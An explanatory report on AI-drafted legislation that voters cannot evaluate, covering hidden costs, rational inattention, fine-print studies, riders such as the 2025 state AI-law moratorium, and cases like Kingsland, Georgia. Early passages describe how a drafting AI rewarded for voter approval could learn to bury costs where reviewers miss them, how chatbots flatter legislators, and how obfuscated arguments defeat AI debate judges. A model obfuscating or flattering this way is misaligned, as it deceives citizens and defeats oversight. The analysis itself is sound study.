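# Complexity and obfuscation in AI-drafted legislation that voters cannot evaluate

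## What does it mean that voters cannot evaluate an AI-drafted law?

AI-drafted legislation is legal text written wholly or partly by an AI system, usually a large language model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. City councils in Brazil and the United States have already adopted laws written this way, and staff in the US Congress use chatbots to draft bills and amendments. People still have to approve the text through the ordinary lawmaking process, either directly in a referendum or through their representatives in a legislature. If the text is long or technical enough, it can become law even though hardly anyone who approved it could explain what it will do.

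In this report, the drafter is whoever writes the text submitted for approval. This is usually an AI system, working alone or under human direction. A reviewer is anyone who examines the draft on citizens' behalf, whether a voter, a legislator, a journalist, an expert or another AI system.

### Approve or reject

In the simplest version, a drafter proposes one complete bill, and citizens vote yes or no on it but cannot amend it. If they vote no, the existing law stays in force. Each voter therefore compares the bill with the existing law, even if someone else could have written a much better bill.

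Let B be what a voter gains from the bill compared with existing law, V the costs she can see in it, and H the costs she cannot see. She votes yes if B > V, but the bill leaves her better off only if B > V + H. When B is between V and V + H, she votes for a bill that would harm her. For example, if new water pipes are worth 100 a year to her, the charge she can see is 70, and a charge she has missed is 50, she votes yes and ends up 20 a year worse off.

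The vote limits V. A drafter can put open costs of up to 99 in the bill and still win this voter's support, but at 101 she votes no. Even with this limit, the drafter has a good deal of power, especially where the existing law is so bad that almost anything improves on it. The vote does not limit H, because H never enters her decision. A wary voter may subtract something for costs she only suspects, but then she will also reject some bills that have no hidden costs.

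The people who direct an AI drafter have the most obvious reason to exploit voters' inability to evaluate a law. *AI-Generated Law*, a May 2025 essay on security researcher Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, argues that AI would let them write their exact preference into the law for every special case, and even do it "surreptitiously". The essay uses political scientist Amy McKay's term "microlegislation" for loopholes that a human reader may not notice until they take effect. Legislators have always carved out loopholes for special interests, so the worry is mainly about scale.

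No one has to intend the deception, though, and the system needs no concept of concealment. A company might train a drafting system by rewarding it whenever citizens approve its bill. Say the system produces two drafts of the same policy, one that states a new water charge in the opening summary and one that leaves it to a schedule at the back. If the second draft wins more votes, training strengthens whatever produced it, and after many rounds the system mostly writes bills with the charge at the back. This happens because the reward depends on the vote, which depends on B − V.

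However, the drafter has less reason to hide the charge if voters will find it on their first water bill and vote against the drafter's next proposal. This deterrent is weakest for costs that take ten years to appear or that nobody can trace to a clause, and it disappears if the company measures nothing after polling day.

So far this argument rests on reasoning about incentives. The published accounts of AI drafting describe people who prompt a chatbot and take the text to a vote themselves, not a system trained on the outcome. A milder version of the problem does appear in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, for which McQue interviewed Monique Priestley, a Vermont legislator who regularly uses language models. Priestley worries that chatbots tend to validate the user's opinions, since a legislator is often building a case for something she already wants to pass.

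Complexity here means anything that makes a text hard to evaluate, such as length, cross-references, exceptions and vague terms, whether or not the law needs it. Obfuscation is complexity added because it makes evaluation harder. Much complexity is not obfuscation. Schneier on Security's *AI Will Write Complex Laws* describes how a legislature that distrusts the executive will spell out details to leave it less discretion. An AI drafter trained on reviewers' approval can obfuscate without intending to, if a complicated draft was chosen over a plain one because of what reviewers missed in it.

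### Four ways a harmful provision gets through

In a fictional example, a city holds a referendum on a 1,000-clause Water Services Bill drafted by an AI system. The bill's headline purpose, to have a private operator replace the city's leaking pipes, is popular. Real bills can be about this long. According to *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel* (Burke, 2025), the US House passed its 2025 defense authorization bill at 1,484 pages, after 338 amendments to a text that had left committee at 1,008 pages. Burke heads the House Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn members' ideas into statutory text.

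The bill could also contain a harmful provision, such as a clause 612 that allows the operator to cut off a household's water ten days after a missed payment. The wording is plain, and most voters who read it would object, but hardly anyone reads that far. The provision survives because of length-driven inattention, the failure to notice something because the text is too long to be worth reading in full. A single diligent reader could end this inattention by writing about the clause in a newspaper column.

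Suppose instead that everybody reads clause 14, which sets a low monthly charge and adds that customers will pay for replacement meters "at the operator's tariff". A meter costs 400 and lasts six years, but the bill does not give the price and the operator has not published its tariff. Voters therefore cannot tell what they will pay, however carefully they read the bill. Economists call a feature like this a shrouded attribute, because it stays hidden although someone could reveal it at almost no cost.

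The problem can also lie in the argument for the bill. Suppose clause 230 lets the operator test for lead every five years, where the old law required a test every year. The clause is short, everyone has read it, and everyone can see what would follow if it were unsafe. They are reassured because the bill comes with a safety case, several hundred steps of chemistry and statistics that conclude the change adds no risk. The conclusion is false, so some step must be wrong, but each one looks sound, and even an expert who is certain that the conclusion is false cannot find the mistake. Researchers who work on supervising AI systems call a similar problem an obfuscated argument. It arises in debate, a method in which two AI systems argue opposing answers before a less capable judge, when a long argument contains a fatal error that neither side can locate, although both know that the conclusion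 is false.

A bill may also be harmful without containing a bad clause. Clause 88 lets the operator charge customers for emergency works without asking the regulator first, which is sensible when a main bursts. Clause 417 counts any week in which the reservoir is below 60 percent as an emergency. Clause 903 puts the operator in charge of the reservoir's level, which someone has to control. Together, these clauses let the operator draw the reservoir down, declare an emergency and charge customers for whatever works it likes. This is a combined effect, a consequence that several provisions have together but none has alone. A reviewer who checks the bill's 1,000 clauses one at a time can miss it because no single clause is wrong.

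An actual bill could easily combine these problems, and voters would probably not read the three reservoir clauses either. Distinguishing them matters because fixing one problem may not fix the others. A fifty-clause limit on bills would probably expose clause 612, but it would do nothing about the tariff in the drawer or the three reservoir clauses, which would fit within the limit.

### Error and disagreement

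Some bad provisions are not hidden. Suppose clause 1 of the Water Services Bill raises the price of water by a fifth, the increase appears on the ballot paper, and the bill passes by 51 to 49. The minority lost the vote and may well be right about the policy, but nobody concealed it from them.

Honest error is hard to tell apart from deliberate obfuscation because both can produce exactly the same wording. One case comes from Kingsland, Georgia, a city of 20,000. Tom's Hardware's *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* relays an investigation by the publication Transformer into the city manager, Lee Spell. In October 2025, Spell gave ChatGPT a one-sentence prompt for an ordinance on backflow, the seepage of used water back into the supply. The chatbot offered a fully formatted ordinance, and he answered "yes" forty seconds later. He also said yes to a fee resolution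 and an implementation guide. The council approved the package almost verbatim two weeks later.

Brian Gaddy, the city's water superintendent, had read the ordinance before it went to the council. When reporters asked him about the fees, he did not recognize a $50 inspection fee, and he said that a $25 annual charge on each device was a mistake and should have been a one-time charge. Spell responded that every ordinance gets human review, which was true of this one in the sense that Gaddy had read it.

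A household pays the same $25 whether a chatbot guessed wrong or somebody planted the fee, and nothing in the account suggests that anyone planted it. But a hidden harm is in the text at least partly because reviewers were likely to miss it, whereas an error gets in regardless of how easy it is to spot. Errors should therefore fall throughout a text, and ordinary proofreading will catch a fair share of them, while obfuscation puts the harm where proofreaders do worst. Errors can still be grave. In 2015, a four-word slip in the Affordable Care Act, which Schneier on Security treats as a typo, nearly brought down the US health reform before the Supreme Court excused it. Kingsland is a small city with small fees, so its case supports only limited conclusions. But if an accident can get past the official who knew the subject best, a provision selected to get past him would presumably be more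 likely to succeed.

### How far AI drafting has gone

The earliest enacted law traced to a chatbot dates from 2023. Ramiro Rosário, a council member in Porto Alegre, Brazil, used ChatGPT to write an ordinance on replacing water meters, and the council passed it unanimously. The other members did not know when they voted that ChatGPT had written it. Schneier on Security does not object to his use of ChatGPT, only to his failure to disclose it before the vote.

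Kingsland used the technology more routinely, and Tom's Hardware mentions 1,974 chat logs. In November 2025 the city used a single-line prompt to generate its policy for complying with a federal anti-discrimination law, and the council adopted it 4–0 four days later. In March 2026 the council voted 3–0 for a data center ordinance that referred to a heavy-industrial zoning district the city's code reportedly does not have. The council rescinded the ordinance two months later, after it came out that the city had skipped the public hearing.

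National governments have begun deliberately building AI into lawmaking. In April 2025 the ruler of Dubai announced that a new Regulatory Intelligence Office in the United Arab Emirates would use AI to suggest regular updates to the law and speed up legislation by as much as 70 percent. Schneier on Security questions the importance of speed, since drafting seldom holds a law up and bargaining often does. It argues that AI instead adds the ability to write separate rules for dozens or thousands of special cases. The Emirates are a federation of monarchies, so the plan does not involve a popular vote. Kazakhstan's parliament has used a model built on more than 800,000 legal acts to draft a bill on children's online safety with over 120 amendments. Qazinform's *Qurultay drafts Kazakhstan's first AI-generated bill* reports that deputies reviewed and refined the proposals before sending the bill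 to the government for its own review. The bill had not yet come to a vote.

Much of the use of AI in US lawmaking involves regulations, which agencies issue without voters' approval. McQue lists a reported plan to draft federal transportation rules with Google's Gemini and experiments at the Department of Education. In July 2025, Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin ordered all state agencies to use software from a start-up, Vulcan Technologies, as part of an effort to cut regulation by a third. Ohio has used an AI tool to revise its administrative law since 2020. McQue reports that no US regulation limits the use of AI to write laws or requires a human to draft them.

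The fullest account of AI drafting in Congress is one Politico published in 2026. Its reporter, Owen Dahlkamp, interviewed eight current and former officials who work or have worked with the House Office of the Legislative Counsel. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* summarizes his findings. Four staffers said AI use was becoming routine in the House. A person who had advised the office said its lawyers spend longer repairing AI-drafted bills than they would need to write them from scratch. Politico also reported that no bill voted on in either chamber has been found to be entirely AI-written. This is weak evidence that there were none, since staffers who draft with AI tend not to mention it, and one of them said it still feels taboo. City councils have passed texts that came almost entirely from a chatbot, but nobody has identified one that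 reached a vote in Congress.

The size of the flood is uncertain. Politico cited Burke's figure of a 72 percent rise in requests to the office, from 3,271 in the first 60 days of the previous Congress to 5,623 in the same period of the current one. In March 2026 testimony reported by The Next Web, he put the increase over the first 13 months at 5.7 percent, from 21,979 to 23,239. Burke did not attribute the 72 percent rise to AI, but he testified that he expected AI to add to the workload.

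AI tools that can draft legislation are spreading in Congress. In 2025 the chair of the House Subcommittee on Modernization and Innovation told a hearing that 150 members' offices had licenses for Microsoft's Copilot assistant and that access would widen in January. One Republican aide told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he uses it to write appropriations amendments.

For *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026), Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues trained a classifier on parliamentary texts from before the chatbot era and on machine-written versions of them. Judging each text as a whole, it flagged 2.1 percent of British written statements from the first months of 2026 and 6.5 percent of Swedish motions from the 2025–26 session. In each country it wrongly flagged only one text from the last period before ChatGPT's release. A keyword search found no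 text that disclosed AI use. Statements and motions are not bills, and a flag may mean that a model heavily edited the text, so these figures are better evidence about disclosure than about who drafts laws.

The AI drafts that reach the House lawyers are a poor guide to what the strongest AI systems can do. Politico's sources describe real faults, such as confusing a tax credit with a deduction or a grant, defining "state" in a way that leaves out Washington, DC, and tribal nations, and citing the wrong statute. But these drafts came from staffers using general chatbots, and the accounts don't include the model versions or the prompts. The sample is probably also skewed toward bad drafts, because AI use is seldom disclosed and lawyers may mistake a good AI draft for a person's work. Daniel Schuman of the American Governance Institute told Politico that AI cannot draft legislation anyone would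 want to enact. That may be fair about the drafts now arriving, but it is weak evidence about a system built for drafting legislation.

The same reporting is better evidence about the reviewers. Staffers who let a chatbot write a bill no longer have to learn the issue as deeply, according to Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol*, so the sponsor's own office knows less about what it is proposing. AI could in principle make up some of the loss, but FedScoop (2026) reported that fewer than 3 percent of the AI bill summaries the Congressional Research Service tested met its standards. To reduce its backlog, Burke's office has opened a "formatting only" track for clients who want their own text laid out as a bill without legal review. Priestley told McQue that a lobbyist could similarly give AI-written language to a committee chair, and it could pass without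 a lawyer ever having read it, though she knew of no case where this had happened.

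## Why do voters leave long laws unread, and when can they do without reading them?

Voters may have reasons other than laziness for never reaching clause 612 of the Water Services Bill. Reading a long law takes hours, and in a large electorate one person's reading almost never changes the result. Economists call it rational inattention when people leave something unread because reading it would probably take more time and effort than it is worth. The idea goes back to the economist Anthony Downs, who in 1957 described voters as consumers weighing what they give up against what they gain.

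### When reading is worth the trouble

A voter reads a bill only if pS > c, where p is the chance that reading it changes the outcome of the referendum, S is what she gains if it does, and c is the effort of reading. p is small because she must find something that changes her vote, and her vote must then decide the referendum. *Are They Willing to Participate?* (2025), a review of research on turnout, points out that a vote is less likely to be decisive the more people vote.

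Suppose a bill contains a hidden charge that would cost a voter 50 a year for twenty years, or 1,000 in all, and her vote has a one in 10,000 chance of being decisive. Even if she knew that reading the bill would reveal the charge, reading it would be worth only 0.1 to her (1,000 ÷ 10,000). At two minutes a clause, the bill's roughly 1,000 clauses would take her 33 hours to read.

A voter who cares about her neighbors has a better reason to read. If the charge falls on 200,000 residents, the total loss is 200 million, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing it is worth 20,000. That would easily justify 33 hours of reading if she knew the charge was there. But if she thinks there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the bill contains such a charge and that everybody else will miss it, the value of reading falls to 20. Caring about her neighbors therefore gives her a much stronger reason to read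 when she already suspects something.

Real voters do seem to give more attention to elections where it matters more. California uses a lottery to order the candidates' names in local elections, so the candidate at the top has no systematic advantage except the position itself. *Rational Inattention and the Size of Government* (Firoozi and Carney, 2025) compared vote shares in 23,000 of these elections and found that being listed first added about 1.5 percentage points. These extra votes presumably come from people who gave the race little attention. The bonus was near zero in races for mayor and reached about 4 points for obscure posts such as public finance officer. The last candidate also got a bonus when the list had five or more names and so took more effort to read.

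These elections were for offices, so they are only indirect evidence about laws. They fit the inequality, since attention fell as information became harder to get and rose with the importance of the office. But this does not protect voters from a hidden charge, because they decide how much to read based on the stakes they can see.

### How few people read fine print

Some of the best data on how many people read legal text comes from consumer contracts. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the license agreement, and most of those read no more than a small part of it.

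In an earlier version of the study, with 66 companies, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009) used a panel of US households that had agreed to let a program record every page they visited and for how long. They counted anyone who kept a license page open for more than a second as a reader. Even by this generous standard, only 0.1 or 0.2 percent of shoppers were readers, whether shoppers were defined as people who had looked at two pages of the site or as people who had started to pay. Since the license was usually easy to find, they concluded that the real obstacle was the effort of reading and understanding it.

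In one respect, a shopper has more reason to read a software license than a voter has to read a bill, because she decides whether the license binds her, while one vote hardly ever decides whether a bill becomes law. If people seldom read terms they can refuse on their own, it would be surprising if many read a 1,000-clause bill, even though a law may matter far more than a license.

Some economists had hoped that a few careful readers would protect everyone else. In a 1979 model, Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde showed that a seller may offer fair terms to all its customers if enough of them read the contract and would leave if the terms were unfair. In one of their numerical examples, a third of the buyers was enough. But Bakos and colleagues estimated that a software company would do better to lose every customer who reads the contract than to offer a single favorable term, maintenance and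 support. They thought this would probably remain true if readers were ten or even a hundred times as common.

In a referendum, too, voters who read the bill do little to protect others unless they tell them what they found. If 0.2 percent of 100,000 voters read the bill and vote no, the yes side loses 200 votes, which matters only in a very close contest.

Few shoppers opened the licenses, but they were more likely to do so when the company was small or the software was free, because they had more reason to be suspicious. Voters might likewise scrutinize a law less if its drafter is established and has a good record.

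In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch offered students membership of a social network called NameDrop. They planted clauses in its terms of service that allowed it to share users' data with the US National Security Agency and their employers, and that demanded a first-born child as payment. According to Sovern, in *Students Agree to Give Up First Born Child to Join Social Network*, the 543 participants were undergraduates in a communications class. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch report that the students spent an average of 51 seconds on the terms, that 93 percent agreed to them, and that about 98 percent missed the planted clauses. Those who declined had spent 90 seconds longer on the terms, and students who felt overloaded with information tended to read less.

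Students joining a website probably thought little was at stake, so the 98 percent figure may not apply to a referendum on the water supply. They also had no newspaper or opposing campaign to read the terms for them. The experiment is good evidence that people will accept an outrageous clause when each of them has to find it alone.

One reader who speaks up can be enough to warn everyone else, but she may take a long time to appear. *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* describes how the software company PC Pitstop put a clause in its license offering a possible reward to users who read it and got in touch. Four months passed before someone noticed and claimed $1,000. If the clause had been harmful, that user could have warned the others, but in a six-week referendum campaign the warning would have come after the vote.

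### Length can also lose votes

A long text can help a drafter hide a provision, but it can also keep the bill from passing, because tired or confused voters often abstain or vote no.

Voters get tired when the ballot is long. In *Ballot Position, Choice Fatigue, and Voter Behaviour*, Augenblick and Nicholson (2016) compared voters who saw the same contest at different positions on the ballot because some places had more local issues than others. The more decisions voters faced before reaching a contest, the more often they skipped it or used a shortcut such as voting for the status quo. They estimate that without this fatigue, abstentions would fall by 8 percent, and 6 percent of the propositions in their data would have passed instead of failing.

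Difficult wording also puts people off. Reilly and Richey (2011), in *Ballot Question Readability and Roll-Off*, examined 1,211 state ballot questions from 1997 to 2007. Roll-off is the share of people who turn out to vote but leave a particular question blank, and harder questions had more of it. They measured difficulty with the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which estimates the years of schooling a reader needs:

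grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The average American reads at about an eighth-grade level, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Are Your State's Ballots Difficult to Understand?* (2011). The titles of statewide ballot measures in 2025 averaged a grade-21 reading level, the highest since Ballotpedia (2025) began tracking them in 2017. New York's averaged grade eight, so a ballot question does not have to be hard to read.

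The record is less alarming than it sounds, because the formula measures only the length of words and sentences. Titles averaged 52 words in 2025, and a title of that length written as one sentence scores grade 21 even if its words average only 1.4 syllables. Reilly, whom Ballotpedia's *Ballot measure readability scores, 2026* quotes, warns that no formula can show how complex the ideas in a passage are. For example, "Shall the city replace its leaking pipes?" would score very well as the title of the Water Services Bill, but voters could not learn from it what clause 612 does.

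The best evidence on whole proposals comes from Switzerland, where the government sends every household a booklet before a referendum. Hessami and Resnjanskij (2018), in *Complex Ballot Propositions, Individual Voting Behavior, and Status quo Bias*, studied 223 federal referendums from 1981 to 2010. They measured a proposal's complexity by the number of words about it in the booklet, and combined this with surveys of how individuals had voted. Raising complexity from the 10th to the 90th percentile lowered approval by 5.6 percentage points, which would be enough to defeat an additional 12 percent of the proposals.

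Complexity makes people more inclined to reject a proposal, but it also leads some of those most inclined to reject it to abstain, so approval falls less than it would if everybody voted. Hessami and Resnjanskij calculate that ignoring these abstentions would overstate the loss of approval by almost half. Less educated voters were more likely than highly educated voters both to abstain and to vote no, and the gap was twice as large for complex proposals as for simple ones.

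An experiment with 240 registered voters in Ohio suggests that the wording of a ballot question can itself affect how people vote. Shulman and colleagues (2022) asked them to vote on real but little-known initiatives from other states, according to a summary in The Journalist's Resource. Participants tended to vote yes when the questions used simple language, and to vote no or abstain when they used jargon and uncommon words. Some of this resistance may be distrust. Voters have told the Center for Civic Design, which studies ballots, that they worry complex text is meant to trick them.

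A drafter who wants the bill to pass therefore loses votes by making it complex. A popular bill can withstand the loss, since a proposal with 65 percent support can lose 5.6 points and still win comfortably. The drafter may also be able to avoid losing some of those votes by writing a short, plain question and putting the long text in the schedules. A system trained on citizens' approval could also end up combining a short question with long schedules.

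However, a plain summary might not remove the whole penalty, because in Switzerland complexity had the same effect on people who had used the official booklet as on those who had not. Presumably complexity also affects voters in other ways, such as through the campaign. Hessami and Resnjanskij's evidence also suggests that the Swiss government did not adjust the complexity of proposals to steer the vote.

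### Voting on someone else's reading

The main reply is that voters can use cues, such as who sponsors a bill or which organizations oppose it, instead of reading the law themselves. A tenant who knows nothing about housing law can learn a good deal from knowing that the landlords' association is paying for the yes campaign.

In 1988, California voters faced five complicated initiatives on insurance. According to *The Times Poll*, in the Los Angeles Times, trial lawyers sponsored Proposition 100, an insurance executive and a state assemblyman sponsored 101, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader sponsored 103, and the insurance industry sponsored 104 and 106. Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, surveyed voters about the five measures and found that badly informed voters who knew where the insurance industry stood could use that knowledge as a shortcut, and voted much as well-informed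 voters did.

Proposition 103 was the only one of the five to pass, with 51.1 percent of the vote, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State Election Returns*. The insurance industry's Proposition 104 got 25.3 percent. Voters had apparently learned enough to tell the measures apart, although the insurers had spent heavily on the campaign.

Lupia's result is less informative about hidden clauses. He counted people as well informed if they knew which measures contained which main policies, such as no-fault insurance or discounts for good drivers. His scale also gave some credit for questions left blank, so the groups probably matched less closely than they seemed to. At best, cues brought voters up to the level of people who knew the main policies, and someone can know all the main policies in the Water Services Bill without having heard of clause 612.

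A cue can warn voters about that clause only if someone they trust has found it and has a reason to speak. Suppose a consumers' association reads only the summary and endorses the bill. Its members then vote yes, repeating the association's mistake. Voters who follow politicians can repeat their mistakes in the same way. In 2025, at least one member of the US House voted for a budget bill without knowing that it contained a moratorium on state AI laws.

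Voters can also learn too little from a sponsor's name. In California the insurers' support was useful because voters could compare their measures with rival ones. But the water operator would support any contract it expected to profit from, with or without the power to cut people off after ten days, so voters cannot use its support to tell the fair version of the bill from the harmful one.

Some voters rely on others by abstaining. In a theory by Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, which Hessami and Resnjanskij draw on, an uninformed voter may do best to abstain and let informed voters who want the same things decide. This works only if those who vote know about the part of the bill that matters. If they have all read only the summary, abstaining leaves the decision to people who lack the same information.

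### Sharing out the reading

Rational inattention is a weaker obstacle for people with an audience. A columnist who finds an important clause deep in a long bill may change thousands of votes, so her reading is much more likely to affect the result than an ordinary voter's. An opposing campaign also has a reason to look for such clauses. Citizens could also divide the bill among themselves so that each has less to read.

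Suppose 1,000 volunteers each read five randomly chosen clauses of the 1,000-clause bill. One volunteer misses clause 612 with probability 0.995. All of them miss it with probability 0.995^1000, or about 0.7 percent. At two minutes a clause, each volunteer reads for ten minutes, which is reasonable to ask of people who would never spend 33 hours reading the whole bill.

Choosing clauses at random is slightly wasteful, since about seven will go unread while others get ten readers or more. An organizer with a list could give every clause exactly five readers, or have 200 volunteers cover the whole bill once. Once people organize the reading, length alone therefore does little to hide a harmful clause, provided that a reader recognizes the harm when she sees it.

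Volunteers already do something similar for consumer contracts. The project Terms of Service; Didn't Read publishes short descriptions explaining individual clauses in websites' terms. *Signed, Sealed,... Confused* (2025) tested these descriptions on members of the public and found that most were easy to understand, but lay people and experts sometimes disagreed about whom a clause favored and how strongly. Even if a bill is divided up so that someone reads every clause, readers may therefore misjudge the clauses they are given.

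If a reader recognizes the harm with probability q, all 1,000 volunteers miss it with probability (1 − 0.005q)^1000, or roughly e^(−5q). That probability is about 8 percent if half of readers would recognize the harm, and 61 percent if one in ten would.

Even this holds only if readers miss clauses independently of one another. Suppose instead that half of all harmful clauses are obvious to everyone and the other half mean nothing to anyone without training in water law. On average a reader still recognizes half of them, but the chance that a harmful clause goes unnoticed is now about 50 percent instead of 8 percent. Adding volunteers with the same background would hardly reduce that chance, but adding a few water engineers might.

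Volunteers will also raise false alarms. If they wrongly object to one clause in twenty, their 5,000 readings will produce about 250 mistaken warnings, and the warning about clause 612 will be mixed in with them. Someone with more expertise then has to go through the list before polling day. This is still much less work than reading the whole bill, but the text has to be final early enough to leave time for it.

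An AI drafter could also make the bill longer with very little effort. If the bill grew to 10,000 clauses and the same 1,000 volunteers read five each, the probability that nobody read clause 612 would be 0.9995^1000, or 61 percent. Bringing the risk back below 1 percent would take 10,000 volunteers. A limit on length would help, and so would AI reviewers if they can read reliably.

Even if every clause gets a reader, that will not reveal the unpublished meter tariff or the combined effect of the three reservoir clauses.

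## How do unrelated clauses get into bills, and how are they caught?

Some provisions are easy to miss because nobody would expect to find them in the bill. A rider is a provision unrelated to a bill's main subject, attached so that it passes with the rest. Suppose the Water Services Bill also has a clause 750 that gives the water operator a ninety-nine-year lease on the city's football ground. Because the lease is part of the bill, voters don't get a separate vote on it, and few would approve it if they did.

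Riders work because people vote on the whole bill, so anyone who wants the new pipes in a bill must also accept the unrelated lease attached to it. The more people need the main bill, the worse a rider can be for them before they reject it. The best place for a rider is therefore a bill that has to pass, such as one that keeps a government funded. A rider is also more likely to survive if it is added late, when reviewers have little time to find it and removing it would delay the rest of the bill.

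A rider can pass even if everyone knows about it. In the earlier example, a voter gained 100 a year from the pipes and could see a charge of 70, which left her 30 better off. If she knows about the lease, she will still vote yes if it costs her 20, but no if it costs her 40. A buried rider is one that many of the people who vote for the bill don't know about. If she is one of them, it can cost her far more than 30 and she will still vote yes.

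### The moratorium on state AI laws

A well-documented recent case is the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending package of more than 1,000 pages that Republicans in the US House were putting together in the spring of 2025. Hendrix (2025) reports in *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation* that Brett Guthrie, who chaired the Energy and Commerce Committee, released his committee's part of the text on Sunday, May 11. It included a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI. According to Tech Policy Press' *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*, the ban sat in a section that gave the Commerce Department money to modernize federal computer systems with commercial AI.

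Opponents found the clause at once, and by May 14 their committee amendment to remove the ban had failed. Fortune (2025) reported on the clause two days later and quoted its wording. The House Rules Committee defeated another attempt to strike it, by Representative Luz Rivas. On May 21 a House subcommittee held a hearing on AI regulation, where arguments centered on the ban, according to MeriTalk's *AI Regulation Debate Heats Up as House OKs State Preemption Bill*. The subcommittee's senior Democrat called the ban a "big handout to Big Tech" in *Statement of Subcommittee Ranking Member Jan Schakowsky* (Schakowsky, 2025). The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214.

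On June 3 Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the budget bill, wrote on X that she had not known about the AI section "on pages 278-279". In the post, which The New Republic reproduces in *MTG Shocked by Terrible AI Rule in Budget Bill She Voted For*, she said she was "adamantly OPPOSED" to the ban and would have voted no if she had known about it. Two days later she chaired a hearing on AI. "I thought I was voting on taxes, energy, and border security," she said, according to MeriTalk.

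Greene, unlike a single voter in a large referendum, could have decided the result. If she had voted no and nobody else had changed sides, the bill would have failed by 214 to 215. Party leaders might then have won over somebody else, or dropped the ban to keep her vote.

Several Democrats replied that she should have read the bill, and one compared her to a performing monkey, the Washington Examiner (2025) reported. But she could have learned about the ban from a news article or a colleague on the committee, without reading 1,000 pages. Presumably she relied on her party's support for the bill, which gave her no information about pages 278 and 279.

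Nobody knows how many other members missed the ban, so it is hard to say whether it was a buried rider in the full sense. Any who did miss it had good reason to keep quiet after the ridicule. Some Republicans certainly knew about the ban and wanted it. Senator Ted Cruz called it "a terrific policy" when NOTUS asked him about Greene's post, and Senator Mike Rounds argued that AI needed a single national policy.

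The clause then spent almost six weeks in the Senate. More than 260 state legislators signed a letter against it, and 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors also opposed it. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now* recounts how Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a milder version, which would have lasted five years and exempted some state laws. The deal collapsed, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the ban. President Trump signed the rest of the bill three days later.

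The 99 to 1 vote exaggerates how unpopular the ban was. Only Thom Tillis voted to keep it, so Cruz and Rounds must have voted to remove a policy they had defended in June. They had probably concluded that it would be removed anyway.

The ban had been public for eleven days when the House voted, and a member who strongly opposed it still missed it. It failed because other people had found it and the Senate could remove it without giving up the tax bill. Voters in a referendum cannot remove a clause. If a newspaper exposed the football ground lease a week before polling day, they would have to either accept the lease or reject the pipes along with it.

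The ban's supporters later tried to put a similar provision in the annual defense bill, which also has to pass. In December 2025 the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said that bill "wasn't the best place" for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Since then the main attempts to override state AI laws have come from the executive branch, and none is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes.

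### Riders that became law

Riders sometimes pass even when someone finds them before the final vote. In November 2025 the Senate agreed on a spending deal to end the longest government shutdown in US history. A clause at the very end of one part of the text let senators sue the government if investigators had sought their phone records without telling them, as Special Counsel Jack Smith had done with several Republican senators. A court could award at least $500,000 for each attempt. Bloomberg Government's *Shutdown Deal Would Let Senators Sue Over Jack Smith Searches* reported the clause before the deal's final passage.

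Most lawmakers had not known that the stopgap bill contained a provision on senators' phone records, according to The Washington Times (2025). House Republicans were angry that the Senate had added it without telling them. But rejecting the bill would have kept the government closed, so they chose to pass it and repeal the provision afterwards, as Bloomberg Government's *House GOP Targets Senator Phone Records Provision in Stopgap* (2025) describes. Trump signed the bill on November 12.

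CBS News' *House votes to repeal shutdown deal provision allowing $500,000 lawsuits from senators* reported that the House voted 426 to 0 to repeal the clause a week after it became law, while the Senate majority leader, John Thune, defended it. The House tried again on January 22, 2026, voting 427 to 0 to attach the repeal as a rider to spending bills that had to pass by the end of the month. Bloomberg Government's *House to Jam Senate by Repealing Power to Sue Over Probe* (2026) covers that vote.

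An older provision went largely unnoticed until after it became law. The Satellite Home Viewer Improvement Act, which President Clinton signed on November 29, 1999, as part of a large spending package, included an amendment under the heading "technical amendments" that added sound recordings to the list of commissioned works that can count as "works made for hire". Musicians who sign their copyrights over to a record company can normally reclaim them after 35 years, but this right does not cover works made for hire. The amendment added only a few words, but it could have prevented musicians from ever reclaiming their recordings.

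Congress had held no hearing on the change. Record companies said it only confirmed existing practice, but musicians protested when they learned of it. Congress repealed it in October 2000 and directed courts to give the amendment no legal weight, which undid most of the damage. Musicians could not have begun reclaiming their recordings until 2013, so without the protests many might have discovered that they had lost this right more than a decade after the vote.

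### Rules about subjects and titles

American states have been putting rules against hidden provisions in their constitutions since the 1790s. In January 1795, Georgia's legislature passed the Yazoo Act, which sold a vast area of the state's western land to private companies. Its caption referred to protecting and supporting the frontier settlements. In *Cady v. Jardine*, a Georgia court later wrote that the act "was smuggled through the legislature" and that the scandal led to a clause in the state's 1798 constitution requiring a law's title to match its contents. According to Judge Lumpkin, quoted in *McFarlin v. Board of Drainage Commissioners*, General James Jackson had pressed for the clause.

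Lumpkin called this account "traditionary history", and it is incomplete. Many of the legislators who voted for the sale had a stake in the land companies and knew what they were selling, so an honest title would have helped the public more than it helped them.

A title rule catches provisions on subjects the title doesn't mention, but a drafter can get around it with a broad title. It also doesn't limit how many subjects a bill may have. New Jersey adopted the first general single-subject rule in 1844, and 43 states now have some version of one, according to *The Single-Subject Rule* (Briffault, 2019). Most of these states put it in the same sentence as the title rule. Of the 24 states where citizens can propose laws, 18 apply a single-subject rule to those proposals too.

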